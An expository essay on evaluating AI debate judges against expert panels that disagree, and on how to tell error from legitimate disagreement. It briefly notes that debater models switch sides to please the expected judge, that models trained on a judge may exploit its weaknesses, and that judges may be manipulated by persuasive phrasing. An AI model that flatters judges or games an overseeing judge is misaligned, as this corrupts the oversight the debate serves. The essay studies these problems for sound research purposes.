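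OpenAI's o3 was the most persuasive model, winning 80% of its simultaneous debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash. In sequential debates, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. Before some debates, the researchers asked models which side they wanted to defend and described a judge who would probably disagree with them. The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to like.

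All four models were more persuasive when they defended the answer they favoured, which Carro and colleagues see as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge chose the same answer to a question whoever argued for it in about 85% of debates on average. If the judge already shared the debaters' opinions, a model defending its own view was also defending the judge's. Carro and colleagues accept that the judge's prior beliefs probably mattered a lot, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from arguing sincerely.

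When debaters argue both sides of a question, their win rates do not show which answer the judge chose. Suppose two models debate whether to adopt a policy, then swap sides and debate it again. If the judge gives the same verdict both times, whether "adopt" or "reject", each model wins once and has a win rate of 50%.

Carro and colleagues also had a version of GPT-5 compare the arguments directly. It rated arguments that went against a model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though models won less often with them. The judge may have been responding to something other than quality, or GPT-5 may have been a poor rater. The researchers did not ask it whether an argument refuted the other side, which centrality and strength measure in Cooper and colleagues' dataset.

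AI raters can also agree with each other for bad reasons. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) examines debate systems that look up evidence. The AI judges' consensus differed most from the official scores on quality, which includes whether the evidence supports the response.

### Verdicts that depart from conventional opinion

In *LLM-judged policy debates*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a procedure in which the judge is supposed to move away from the usual view. He thinks conventional wisdom about many policies conflicts with details that experts know, but that people accuse experts of political bias when they point this out. Language models tend to repeat the conventional view when someone asks them about a policy, yet they also know most of the details. His draft has four steps:

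1. Two debaters and a language-model judge each publish a short position on a policy claim, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100.
2. Each debater writes an analysis of up to about 2,000 words that cites expert sources.
3. The judge responds to both analyses and publishes a new position.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 twice more, and the judge's last position is the verdict.

Hanson expects the verdict to depend less on conventional wisdom and more on how expert knowledge bears on the claim. Suppose the judge's support for a policy falls from 70 to 30 out of 100 because a debater points out well-established results that count against it. The judge would lose points for this change if scored against a panel that still holds the conventional view, but could get credit for it if scored using expert ratings of the arguments.

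But a large change of position isn't necessarily an improvement. One reader of Hanson's post worries that language models are so easy to manipulate that the debates would become a contest of "magic phrases". Another replies that people already accuse language models of bias, and that nobody watching can trace how the models reach their answers. Hanson doesn't explain how to tell a good change from a bad one. Researchers could have experts rate each analysis without seeing the judge's response, then check whether the judge changed position more after the analyses the experts rated highly.

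### Whether better arguments lead to better conclusions

Cooper and colleagues also claim that evaluating arguments helps people reach conclusions. Their evidence is that people usually consider arguments when thinking about philosophical questions. This shows that people rely on arguments, but not that arguments improve their conclusions.

Experts who agree about every argument can still split six to four because they weigh a policy's effects differently. A judge could match all their ratings of the arguments and still have no basis for choosing "adopt" or "reject". Both debaters might also miss the most important consideration, and rating their arguments perfectly would not lead the judge to it.

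Combining ratings is also difficult. Under Cooper and colleagues' rubric, centrality times strength is roughly the proportion by which a critique should reduce the confidence of someone who found the position convincing. Two unrelated critiques that each score 0.5 should therefore reduce full confidence to 25%, but if they make the same point in different words, they should reduce it only to 50%. A reader can't tell from the separate ratings whether the critiques overlap, and the ratings don't account for any reply from the position's defender.

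For these reasons, argument ratings are more useful as a second score than as a replacement for an answer key. They can show whether a judge understood the debate, but a government that has to decide still needs a verdict.

Evidence from factual questions suggests that hearing arguments can improve conclusions. In the COVID-19 experiments in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the correlation between judges' final answers and the truth was 0.41 after a debate and 0.20 after consultancy. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, debate improved the labels for code and logic problems in three of five pairings of debaters and judges. Neither result shows whether judges whose ratings of arguments match those of experts also reach better conclusions.

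A direct test would be to train a judge on expert ratings of arguments, then check whether it answers more questions correctly in a field with known answers. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports on the first step, training the judge. Before training, a small open model scored 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert considered nearly worthless at 0.9 or higher. After training, it scored none of them that high. The researchers haven't yet tested whether such a judge can help models produce better reasoning, and they expect that models trained to get high scores from it would learn to exploit its weaknesses.

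The Conceptual Reasoning Index already includes 407 decision theory questions with correct answers, which researchers could use for the second half of the test. Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of them right, so they would need a weaker model with more room to improve.

For policy questions, experts could rate arguments about what a policy will do before anyone knows the result. If the side with the better-rated arguments turned out to be right more often than the side most of the experts had chosen, the ratings would contain information that a vote misses. Questions about values can't be tested this way. Researchers could check whether training on argument ratings makes a judge's answers to these questions more consistent, but consistent answers can still reflect bad values.

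## When expert disagreement is error and when it is the answer

The four experts who voted "reject" may have made a mistake, or they may have good reasons to differ. Which answer key makes sense depends largely on whether they were mistaken. People who favour the panel majority are usually thinking of disputes that better information would resolve, while people who favour the panel distribution or the response set are thinking of disputes that would continue even with better information.

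A split can come from at least five sources:

- Inconsistency: an expert would answer differently on another day.
- Overlooked facts: an expert has missed something that a colleague noticed.
- Different readings: the experts are answering different questions.
- Unsettled facts: the answer depends on something nobody can yet find out.
- Different values or standards: the experts agree on the facts and still prefer different outcomes.

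One panel can contain all five. It helps to test for them in roughly this order, because asking what values lie behind a vote is of little use if the expert would change that vote next week.

### Experts who disagree with themselves

Researchers can test an expert's consistency by asking the same question again after enough time for the expert to forget the first answer. Professionals can do badly on this test. In a 2016 article for the *Harvard Business Review*, Daniel Kahneman and three co-authors reported that when software developers estimated the same job on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71% on average. When pathologists rated the same biopsies twice, the correlation between their ratings was 0.61.

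A repeat survey also shows how much of a split random slips could explain. Suppose every expert has a settled view but gives the other answer by accident with probability $e$. An expert who answers twice will then switch with probability $2e(1-e)$. To turn a unanimous panel into a 60 to 40 split, $e$ would have to be 0.4, and about 48% of the experts would switch when asked again. If far fewer do, the split is mostly real. The researcher can also correct the shares. If a share $s$ of the panel said "adopt", the share who really favour it is about

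$$t = \frac{s - e}{1 - 2e}$$

If a quarter of the experts switch, $e$ is about 15%, and an observed 60% becomes 64%. These estimates are rough for a panel of ten, but they suggest that slips alone rarely produce a split as even as six to four.

Noise audits, which Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularized in their book *Noise*, instead give several professionals identical cases and measure how far apart their answers are. In an example from the economist Jason Collins, one person recommends a price of $200 and another recommends $400. The difference is $200 and the average is $300, so the noise for that pair is about 67%. The audit averages this figure over all possible pairs.

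The median difference between underwriters' prices for identical policies at one insurance company was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For claims adjusters' payouts on identical claims, it was 43%. In a survey, 828 senior executives from various industries typically expected a difference of about 10%.

The audit alone doesn't reveal what causes these large differences between professionals, since an underwriter who prices erratically and one who is always stricter than colleagues both raise the score. Collins points out that an audit needs no answer key, because two inconsistent decisions can't both be right. That is a fair assumption for an insurer that wants to charge one price for one risk, but a panel on ethics or policy would first have to establish that only one answer can be right. Kahneman defined noise as variability "where you don't want it", as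 The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* reports, and he considered diversity of opinion highly desirable in many situations. Whether a spread of answers counts as noise therefore depends partly on what the answers are for.

Asking experts twice in the same way can also miss a bias that affects both answers. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers and other academics versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by causing one death. The philosophers' judgements depended on which version came first. This effect was no smaller for philosophers than for the other academics, and no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues or said they already had a stable opinion. Making people wait and encouraging them to consider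 other versions of the case didn't reduce it either.

A researcher can't rely on experts to say whether their own views are stable. It is safer to show half the panel the considerations for "adopt" first and the other half the considerations for "reject" first, then swap the order in a repeat survey. This would identify the individuals who change their minds. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's result shows only that the group's answers shifted, because each philosopher saw the cases in one order.

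An expert's inconsistency is a fault in the data, not a reason to prefer any of the three keys. The remedy is to ask each expert the same question several times and use their usual answer, whichever key is being built.

### Facts that some experts have missed

If experts disagree because some of them missed facts, the disagreement should shrink when they see each other's reasons. This is the purpose of adjudication, in which the experts discuss a case until they agree on an answer or confirm that they still disagree.

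Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared adjudication with a majority vote. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,958 photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the blood vessels there. They used five grades, from no disease to the most advanced form. They then discussed every image they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

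Each specialist working alone found between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the consensus graded moderate or worse. A majority vote of the three found 88.1%, and the specialists identified the remaining 11.9% only through discussion. Discussion raised the grade more often than it lowered it, which makes sense if one specialist had seen a small sign of disease that the other two had missed.

Three general ophthalmologists graded the same images, and a retina specialist reviewed the 193 cases where their majority differed from the consensus. The most common cause, at 36%, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as marks from dust on the lens, which can look like disease. These are ordinary errors, and an answer key would be worse if it preserved them as a spread of opinion.

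Errors in the majority-vote key also hid most of a model's improvement at detecting mild or worse disease. When the researchers gave the image-grading model they were training sharper pictures, its score rose by less than 1% against the majority vote. Measured against the consensus, the score went from 0.952 to 0.984, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Krause and colleagues had no independent record of which eyes were diseased, so "missed" here means that the same three specialists later settled on a different answer. They may sometimes have deferred to whoever argued most confidently, but this is unlikely to explain most of the changes. The reviewer found errors such as missed microaneurysms, which one doctor can point to and another can see. In a policy debate, an expert may give way in a meeting without such concrete evidence.

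Experts checking news stories can miss errors too. In *NewsBench* (2026), agreement among domain experts verifying factual claims was only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fact-checker then reviewed over 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. In 60% of them, the AI judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

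Adjudication aims at one answer, so it can remove valid disagreement when a question has several good answers. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) designed a procedure to remove mistakes but keep other differences. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences from ChaosNLI, the dataset with a hundred labels per item, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. They could give a pair more than one label. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and reasons without names, including their own, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label, without having to agree with the others.

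Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reason for it in a second round. In one item, annotators read that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and judged whether preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator said this followed from the text, one said the text contradicted it, and two said the text left it open. The first two rejected their own reasons in the second round, so the only remaining answer was that the text left it open.

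| Labels that count as valid | Distinct labels across 500 items | Average per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Labels whose own author still accepts the reason | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Labels whose reason most other annotators accept | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

About 15% of the distinct labels were therefore errors by the annotators' own later judgement. Many items kept more than one label, which supports the view that the same data contains both mistakes and legitimate variation. But which labels count as mistakes depends on who judges them. In the preprint example, one annotator rejected their own reason for "contradicts", while two of the other three accepted it, so a rule based on colleagues' opinions would have kept that label.

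The annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers. They were more careful than a typical crowd, but they weren't experts deciding a hard question in their field. The procedure would still suit an expert panel, because anonymous written reasons reduce the pressure to defer. To use it on the policy question, a researcher would collect a short reason from each of the ten experts, circulate the reasons without names, and ask everyone to judge them all a month later. An expert who then rejects their own reason has identified an error without pressure from colleagues.

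If experts come to agree because they learned something, verdicts should be scored against the answer they reach afterwards. Asking each expert which fact changed their mind gives some protection against mere deference. Having a second panel judge the same questions separately gives more, because two groups are unlikely to reach the same answers through deference alone.

### Experts who answer different questions

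Some experts disagree only because they understood the question differently. A researcher can test for this by asking each expert to write down how they read the question, then putting every version to the whole panel. If the experts agree on the answer to each version, the original wording caused the split.

This happened among the retina specialists, who were also grading swelling at the centre of the retina, using fatty deposits as a sign of it. Under the protocol, deposits counted only if they were within one disc diameter of the centre (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye), but some specialists had been counting them up to two disc diameters away. They noticed this during adjudication and regraded the images. A vote could not have revealed this difference, because every specialist was applying their own rule correctly.

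Two scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) disagreed for a similar reason about a criticism of a research paper. One judged a narrow factual point in the criticism. The other gave credit for its broader concern that the paper had applied relations from low-frequency measurements to a high-frequency one. An AI system asked to predict whether the scientists would agree checked only the narrow point and predicted that they would. An AI judge in a debate could make the same mistake by settling on one reading of a question without noticing that half the panel had used another.

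When experts disagree because they read the question differently, the researcher should split it into separate questions and build an answer key for each. Pooling the votes would mix answers to different questions. For example, if a policy question doesn't say when the policy would start, a 6 to 4 vote may combine experts who all said yes to starting it eventually with experts who were divided on starting it this year.

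Sometimes, though, clarifying a question means making a choice. Krause and colleagues found grey areas between grades that the official definitions didn't cover, such as whether an image with many haemorrhages was moderate or severe. The specialists resolved many of these cases by agreeing on finer definitions. Their consensus is a sensible convention, but three other equally competent specialists might have drawn the line elsewhere. Scoring against such a key measures whether a judge follows the panel's convention, which a judge can't do without being told what it is.

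### Facts that nobody can settle yet

Experts who read the same evidence with equal care may still disagree because the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* with dermatologists who looked at photographs of skin conditions. Each dermatologist ranked the likely conditions from 419 possibilities. For one image, two of six dermatologists put a harmless growth of blood vessels first, and another named only melanoma, a dangerous cancer.

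Stutz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in such a case. Annotation uncertainty comes from unreliable raters, so more raters, better training or better tools can reduce it. Inherent uncertainty arises when the photograph doesn't contain enough information to identify the condition. Asking more dermatologists or having them discuss the case won't reduce it.

They replaced the single answer key with many possible ones. For each image, a statistical model generated 1,000 sets of weights over the conditions, all compatible with the dermatologists' rankings. The researchers then checked how often the same condition came first. If $\lambda_k$ is the weight on condition $k$ and $b$ stands for the rankings, then

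$$\text{annotation certainty} = \max_y \; P\left(y = \arg\max_k \lambda_k \mid b\right)$$

Certainty is the probability that the leading answer would keep its lead if we knew the true weights. In the simplest version, where each rater names one answer and all splits are equally likely beforehand, a 6 to 4 panel gives "adopt" a certainty of 73%. A panel of 100 that splits 60 to 40 gives it 98%. The extra experts make it almost certain that "adopt" is the more popular answer among similar experts, but its weight stays near 60% because asking more people doesn't make the question clearer.

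For at least a quarter of the skin images, the certainty was well below 100%. The measured accuracy of an AI classifier could differ by up to 4% between the most and least favourable keys. Stutz and colleagues also scored four classifiers on whether they found the two or three most plausible conditions instead of only the top one. Accuracy fell sharply, and the classifiers' ranking changed.

From the rankings alone, their model can't distinguish disagreement caused by an unclear image from disagreement caused by some dermatologists being careless. They acknowledge this, and it is a good reason to run the other tests first. A case that is inherently uncertain in their sense can still have a right answer. The patient has one condition or another, and a biopsy might identify it even though the dermatologists couldn't from the photograph.

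To find out whether experts disagree about a policy because the facts are unsettled, the researcher can ask them for forecasts separately from their verdicts. For example, the researcher can ask how likely the policy is to eliminate more than 20,000 jobs, and what evidence would change that estimate. If the experts who chose "reject" give much higher probabilities than the others, and can say what evidence would lower them, the dispute is at least partly about a fact.

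The best answer key for that part is the eventual outcome, when there will be one. Until then, a judge should state a probability, and the researcher can compare it with an estimate based on the panel's forecasts and its record on similar questions. As with the 7 to 4 vote discussed earlier, that estimate can differ a lot from the vote shares. A majority answer without a probability is a poor key. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the answers in a key are uncertain enough, a real expert may score no better than someone labelling at random. A debate experiment with such a key might find no difference between a good judge and a bad one.

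### Experts with different values or standards

To test whether the experts disagree about values, the researcher gives them all the same forecast. For instance, the panel is told to assume that the policy will lift 100,000 people out of poverty and cost 20,000 jobs, then asked whether the government should adopt it. If all ten now agree, they had disagreed because their forecasts differed. If they still split six to four, they probably weigh poverty against employment differently. The researcher can then vary the number of jobs lost to find the most each expert would accept for that reduction in poverty, which may be 40,000 for one and only 10,000 for another.

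One weakness of the method is that people don't always reason from an assumption they find implausible. An economist who thinks the policy will destroy 200,000 jobs may agree to assume 20,000 and still answer with the larger figure in mind. Asking for a reason along with the answer helps catch this.

The three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) seem to have applied different standards. The researchers made up messages about mental health problems, and the psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to them on eight five-point scales. They disagreed most about whether the AI had been clear about its limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 on this scale, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4.

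In interviews afterwards, the strict psychiatrist said that a response earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Both applied their standards carefully and consistently.

A stricter rubric that said "give a 4 only if the response states that it is an AI" would probably have made the ratings agree. But the psychiatrists would still have disagreed about whether a good response needs that statement, and someone would have had to decide that to write the rubric. Researchers can tell whether experts differ in their standards or only in how they read the scale by clarifying the question and checking whether the experts still disagree about which version of it matters.

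Jafari and colleagues conclude that such conflicts are irreducible and that averaging the ratings produces a score that reflects no psychiatrist's judgement. The claim about averaging is well supported, at least for this scale, but the claim that the conflicts are irreducible goes further than their evidence. There were only three psychiatrists, and although they discussed practice examples before they began, they never met to adjudicate their final ratings. Interviewing them afterwards may also have made their reasons sound more systematic than they were. Still, this is one of the few studies that trace disagreement among experts, rather than crowd workers, to what the experts say they value. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) likewise extends to experts the idea that disagreement can carry information.

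If a panel answers many questions, its pattern of disagreement offers another clue. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the VariErr data to see whether the annotators behaved like people measuring one shared truth. They modelled the chance that judge $k$ would accept the label that annotator $i$ gave to item $j$:

$$\text{logit } P(\text{accept}) = \alpha + u_i + v_k + w_j + z_{ik}$$

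Here $u_i$ is how acceptable annotator $i$'s labels are in general, $v_k$ is how lenient judge $k$ is, $w_j$ is how easy item $j$ is, and $z_{ik}$ is how well annotator $i$ and judge $k$ agree as a pair. If people are all aiming at one truth, most of the variation should come from the items, because some are hard for everyone. If people hold several coherent outlooks, more of the variation should come from the people, and certain pairs should regularly accept each other's reasoning.

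The standard deviations were 1.08 for judges, 0.97 for items, 0.48 for pairs and 0.13 for annotators. Chew and colleagues take this as a sign that the task has more than one valid answer. The case isn't strong, because items mattered almost as much as judges, and a large judge effect may only mean that some people are stricter. The pair effect is the most relevant figure, but it comes from four people and could also arise because two of them shared a bad habit or the same training. Chew and colleagues accept this, calling their result "evidence toward, not a proof of" legitimate variation.

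When experts disagree because their values differ, the majority answer isn't correct just because most of them chose it. The panel distribution is suited to testing whether a judge understands how informed opinion divides, and the response set is suited to testing whether the verdict is defensible.

### Disagreement that survives discussion

Disagreement can't be assumed legitimate just because it remains after experts have talked, as a project by the Forecasting Research Institute shows. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent records. They spent about eight weeks in 2023 reading each other's arguments and looking for the points on which they really differed.

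Their views barely moved. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.12%. Each side could describe the other's position well, so misunderstanding didn't explain the gap. The two groups also expected fairly similar things in the next few years. Much of the difference came from general outlook, such as how strong a case someone needs before predicting a sharp break with the past.

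Yet the question has an answer, because AI either will or won't cause such a catastrophe by 2100. The two groups can't both have well-calibrated estimates, however thoughtfully they reached them. Disagreement that outlasts a long discussion may mean that no fact exists, but it may equally mean that the fact can't be established, or that people's starting assumptions are hard to shift with arguments.

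Agreement after a discussion also doesn't prove that the original disagreement was an error. The experts may have corrected a mistake or merely grown tired of arguing. Instructions like those Cooper and colleagues gave their raters discourage agreeing out of fatigue, but can't rule it out.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) suggests assuming that a right answer exists and working out what the disagreement then implies about the experts. If two experts differ on 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates must add up to at least 20%. If a question splits a panel six to four, at least four experts are wrong. That is easy to believe when the question is a hard forecast. But if panels kept splitting this way even though their members rarely err on questions that can be checked, a researcher would have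 reason to doubt that the disputed questions have one right answer.

### What makes a disagreement reasonable

The response set depends on experts calling each other's answers reasonable, and philosophers have argued at length about what that could mean. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls attributed the persistent disagreement among free and thoughtful people about religion and morality to the "burdens of judgment." The evidence is complex and conflicting, and people who agree about which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Concepts are vague at the edges, and each person's experience shapes how they apply them. There are often moral considerations on both sides, and no society has room for every value.

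Rawls distinguished the burdens of judgment from prejudice, self-interest and plain error, which also cause disagreement but don't make it reasonable. His list of burdens corresponds fairly closely to different readings, unsettled facts and different values. It doesn't cover an expert who contradicts last month's answer or has overlooked an exemption in the bill. On this account, the response set should be built after the tests for inconsistency and missed facts, or it will include answers that the experts who gave them would withdraw.

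Rawls was asking when citizens may use the power of the state to impose their views on each other, and he was careful not to say that every reasonable view is true. A view can be reasonable in his sense and still be false, so his account doesn't justify using the response set as an answer key for factual questions.

A more recent dispute concerns how people should respond when they find that an equally capable person disagrees with them. David Christensen's example is a group of friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, and a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Christensen thinks she should become about equally confident in both figures. She can't dismiss her friend's answer just because it differs from hers, since that assumes she got it right. Adam Elga defends a similar position, the equal weight view. He thinks her confidence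 should depend on how likely she would have thought, before they did the sum, that each of them would get it right.

Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the evidence. If one expert has assessed the evidence correctly and the other has misjudged it, the first has a better basis for their view, so it seems odd that both should move to the midpoint. Christensen and Elga can answer that neither expert knows which of them made the mistake.

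The dispute affects how a researcher should run a panel. Experts who follow Elga will move towards the middle once they learn how their colleagues voted, even if they have learned nothing new about the policy. A second vote would then show more agreement, but the increase would not be independent confirmation. This is another reason to record each expert's opinion before they hear from the others. Experts who follow Kelly may hold firm, so some of the disagreement left after discussion could reflect different views about how to respond to disagreement.

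Elga also accepts that his rule has less force in moral and political disputes. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions, so neither has much reason to regard the other as equally reliable on the subject. The same may be true of an economist and an ethicist on one panel, since each may respect the other's expertise but doubt that it is the kind the question requires.

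Philosophers disagree about whether one body of evidence can justify two different conclusions. Some think it always supports exactly one degree of confidence. If they are right, two experts who have the same evidence and disagree about a forecast can't both be fully rational, and a response set for that forecast is a list of excusable mistakes. Others think the evidence can leave some latitude, so more than one forecast may be justified, though one will still turn out to be closer to the outcome. Neither position settles disagreements about values, which experts can have even when they agree on what the evidence shows.

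### Questions with a costly answer and questions with none

Debate researchers have argued about the same distinction. The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has sketched a safety case for debate, a structured argument that a system trained through debate would be safe to use. The argument assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. To make this assumption plausible, the team limits the sketch to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes any that involve value judgements.

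In the online discussion of the sketch, one critic doubted that this leaves out enough. He worried that people easily accept bad philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them, citing academic philosophers who confidently hold opposing positions for whole careers. He thought people might still make slow progress if left alone, but that the process is fragile and might not withstand AI systems trained to persuade. He added that we can see formal theories in philosophy fail on some questions, but can't say exactly where they hold.

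One of the debate researchers was more hopeful. Newtonian physics is wrong, he argued, but people could tell where it had been tested and where it began to fail long before anyone had a better theory. Debaters might similarly show a judge that existing theories don't settle a particular question. The judge could then decline to answer, which is safer than guessing. The critic replied that decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, is far more confusing than this comparison suggests.

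Another participant thought they were conflating two problems. Some questions have answers that take a great deal of work to find. These will cause trouble for debate, but they will also appear in technical fields, probably sooner. Other questions, among which he included ethics and much of decision theory, have no answer to find, and people can only weigh their intuitions against each other and decide what they want. He considered this a separate problem from making debate work.

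This distinction is the right one for an answer key. If a question has an answer that is hard to find, the key should aim at the truth, using something such as an adjudicated answer, a probability or a later outcome. If there is no answer to find, the panel's distribution or response set is the most a researcher can hope for. But the exchange also shows that well-informed people can disagree about which group a question belongs to. The researcher can't always sort questions by subject, because some disagreements in ethics come from plain mistakes and some in engineering come from different values.

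### Testing the six to four panel

Here is how the tests might go for the ten experts and their policy. The details are invented and tidier than a real panel's would be.

| Test | What the researcher learns | Vote afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again, twice, with the order of considerations swapped | One "adopt" expert wavers, choosing "adopt" two times out of three | 6 to 4 |
| Circulate anonymous reasons | One "reject" expert didn't know that the bill exempts small firms, and changes sides | 7 to 3 |
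| Clarify the question | One "reject" expert objected only to starting this year, and accepts a start within five years | 8 to 2 |
| Have everyone assume the same forecasts | One "reject" expert expects heavy job losses, and would choose "adopt" without them | 9 to 1 on those forecasts |
| Ask about priorities | The last "reject" expert thinks it unfair to make these taxpayers bear the cost, whatever the benefits | 9 to 1 on those forecasts |

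The four experts who voted against in the first vote each had a different reason. A judge that matched the original 60 to 40 split would have matched a result that partly reflected one expert's ignorance of the bill and another's reading of the question. The corrected vote of eight to two is a better basis for any answer key, as long as the debaters' question also specifies a start within five years.

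Of the two remaining opponents, one disagrees about jobs, so the researcher should ask the AI judge for a probability of heavy job losses and score it separately, ideally once the result is known. The other disagrees about fairness, and no result will show who was right. The researcher can use the 9 to 1 distribution, or ask the other nine experts whether a competent colleague could reject the policy as unfair. If most say yes, "reject" belongs in the response set even though only one expert chose it for that reason.

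Another panel could start with the same six-to-four vote for "adopt" but be divided over values. This would be the case if nobody wavers, no reason contains a mistake, everyone reads the question the same way, and the vote stays six to four when all ten assume the same forecasts. Calling "adopt" correct would then reflect only that the researcher happened to recruit more people with one set of priorities. If instead all four opponents had overlooked the same exemption, and the vote after adjudication was 10 to 0, "adopt" would be the obvious answer key.

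Repeating the whole procedure for every question would take a lot of the experts' time. Written reasons take the least time and are probably the most informative part, because they can expose both missed facts and different readings, and suggest whether an expert is worried about a forecast or a principle. A researcher with a limited budget could collect reasons for every question and use repeat surveys and agreed forecasts only where the reasons leave the source of the split unclear.

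## How the choice of answer key changes debate results

Suppose researchers want to know which of two debate procedures is better. The procedures might differ in the number of rounds or in which model judges. The researchers run both on three questions that a panel of ten experts has already answered, and collect a graded verdict each time.

### Two procedures and three questions

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
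|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the panel that chose A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Weight on A under procedure X | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Weight on A under procedure Y | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The panel majority chose A on the first two questions and B on the third. X favours the majority's answer on all three, so it scores three out of three. Y leans slightly towards B on question 2, so it scores two.

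Y does much better than X when scored against the panel distribution. X differs from the panel's share by 0.05 on question 1 and by 0.35 on each of the other two, a mean distance of 0.25. Y differs by 0.05, 0.15 and 0.05 on the three questions, a mean of 0.08.

For the response set, suppose the experts find only A reasonable on question 1 but accept both answers on questions 2 and 3. Both procedures favour A on question 1, and either answer counts as correct on the other two, so the procedures tie.

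If the questions are factual, the researchers could also use the vote to estimate the probability that A is correct. If each expert is right 65% of the time, independently of the others, that probability is 99% after a 9 to 1 vote for A, 78% after a 6 to 4 vote for A and 22% after a 6 to 4 vote against A. X is now closer to these probabilities than Y is.

| Answer key | X | Y | Better procedure |
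|---|---|---|---|
| Panel majority (verdicts that match) | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | X |
| Panel distribution (mean distance) | 0.25 | 0.08 | Y |
| Response set (acceptable verdicts) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Tie |
| Estimated probability that A is correct (mean distance) | 0.13 | 0.23 | X |

Three questions are far too few to compare X and Y reliably, and Y would have matched the majority every time if it had put 0.51 on A in question 2 instead of 0.45. But more questions wouldn't necessarily make the answer keys rank X and Y the same way. If X always puts a very high probability on one answer and Y always spreads its probability on contested questions, X will keep winning under some keys and Y under others. Guerdan and colleagues found similar reversals when they chose between AI judges outside debate.

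Each key can also give a good score to a bad procedure. A procedure that ignores the debate and always answers 0.6 has a mean distance from the panel of 0.17, which is lower than X's. Under the response set, a coin toss would give an acceptable verdict on 2.5 of the three questions on average. X scores perfectly against the majority even though it is equally one-sided on all three questions, so its verdicts don't show which question the experts nearly agreed on.

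### Two meanings of 0.6

The procedures rank differently in the second and fourth rows of the results table because the verdict is scored as an answer to a different question in each. A weight of 0.6 on A could mean that the judge is 60% confident that A is right, or that the judge expects 60% of experts to choose A. These two numbers can differ widely, because a judge may be nearly certain both that a common belief in a field is wrong and that most people in the field hold it.

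*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 60% of people choose one label and 40% choose the other. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error if the majority label counts as correct. The same prediction is a poor forecast of how people answered, because it gives no probability to the label that 40% chose.

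Researchers therefore have to tell the judge which number they want. They can measure the judge's confidence by asking, "How likely is it that A is the correct answer?" To get a forecast of the experts' answers, they can ask, "Ten economists answered this question before the debate. What share of them chose A?" If they only tell the judge to "give a probability for A", the judge has to guess which they mean, and two judges who guess differently will get different scores even if they understood the debate equally well.

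The wording can also affect the debaters. If they know the judge will forecast the panel's answers, their most useful evidence may be a survey of economists or a statement from a professional body. The debate would then be about what experts think of the policy and might hardly address whether it is a good idea. One way to avoid this is to have the debaters argue about the policy as usual and ask the judge for the forecast afterwards.

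Asking the judge for both its confidence in an answer and a forecast of the panel's opinions takes little extra effort. Researchers can compare the confidence with an outcome, an adjudicated answer or an estimated probability, and compare the forecast with the panel distribution. When a question is about values, it may be unclear what "correct" means, so the forecast may be the only one they can score.

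### When a debate turns up a decisive argument

Suppose the panel has split six to four in favour of a policy. During the debate, one side shows that the cost estimate behind most of the objections counts an expense twice. The judge checks the figures, confirms the error and raises its confidence in "adopt" from 0.6 to 0.95.

Debate is meant to produce changes like this. But if the researchers score the judge's confidence against the panel's earlier split, the distance between the two rises from zero to 0.35, while a judge who ignored the debate and stayed at 0.6 would get a perfect score.

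But a judge who is forecasting the panel's earlier answers should barely change the forecast. The experts voted before anyone pointed out the mistake, so the correction didn't affect their votes. At most, knowing about the mistake might help the judge guess how many of them relied on the faulty estimate.

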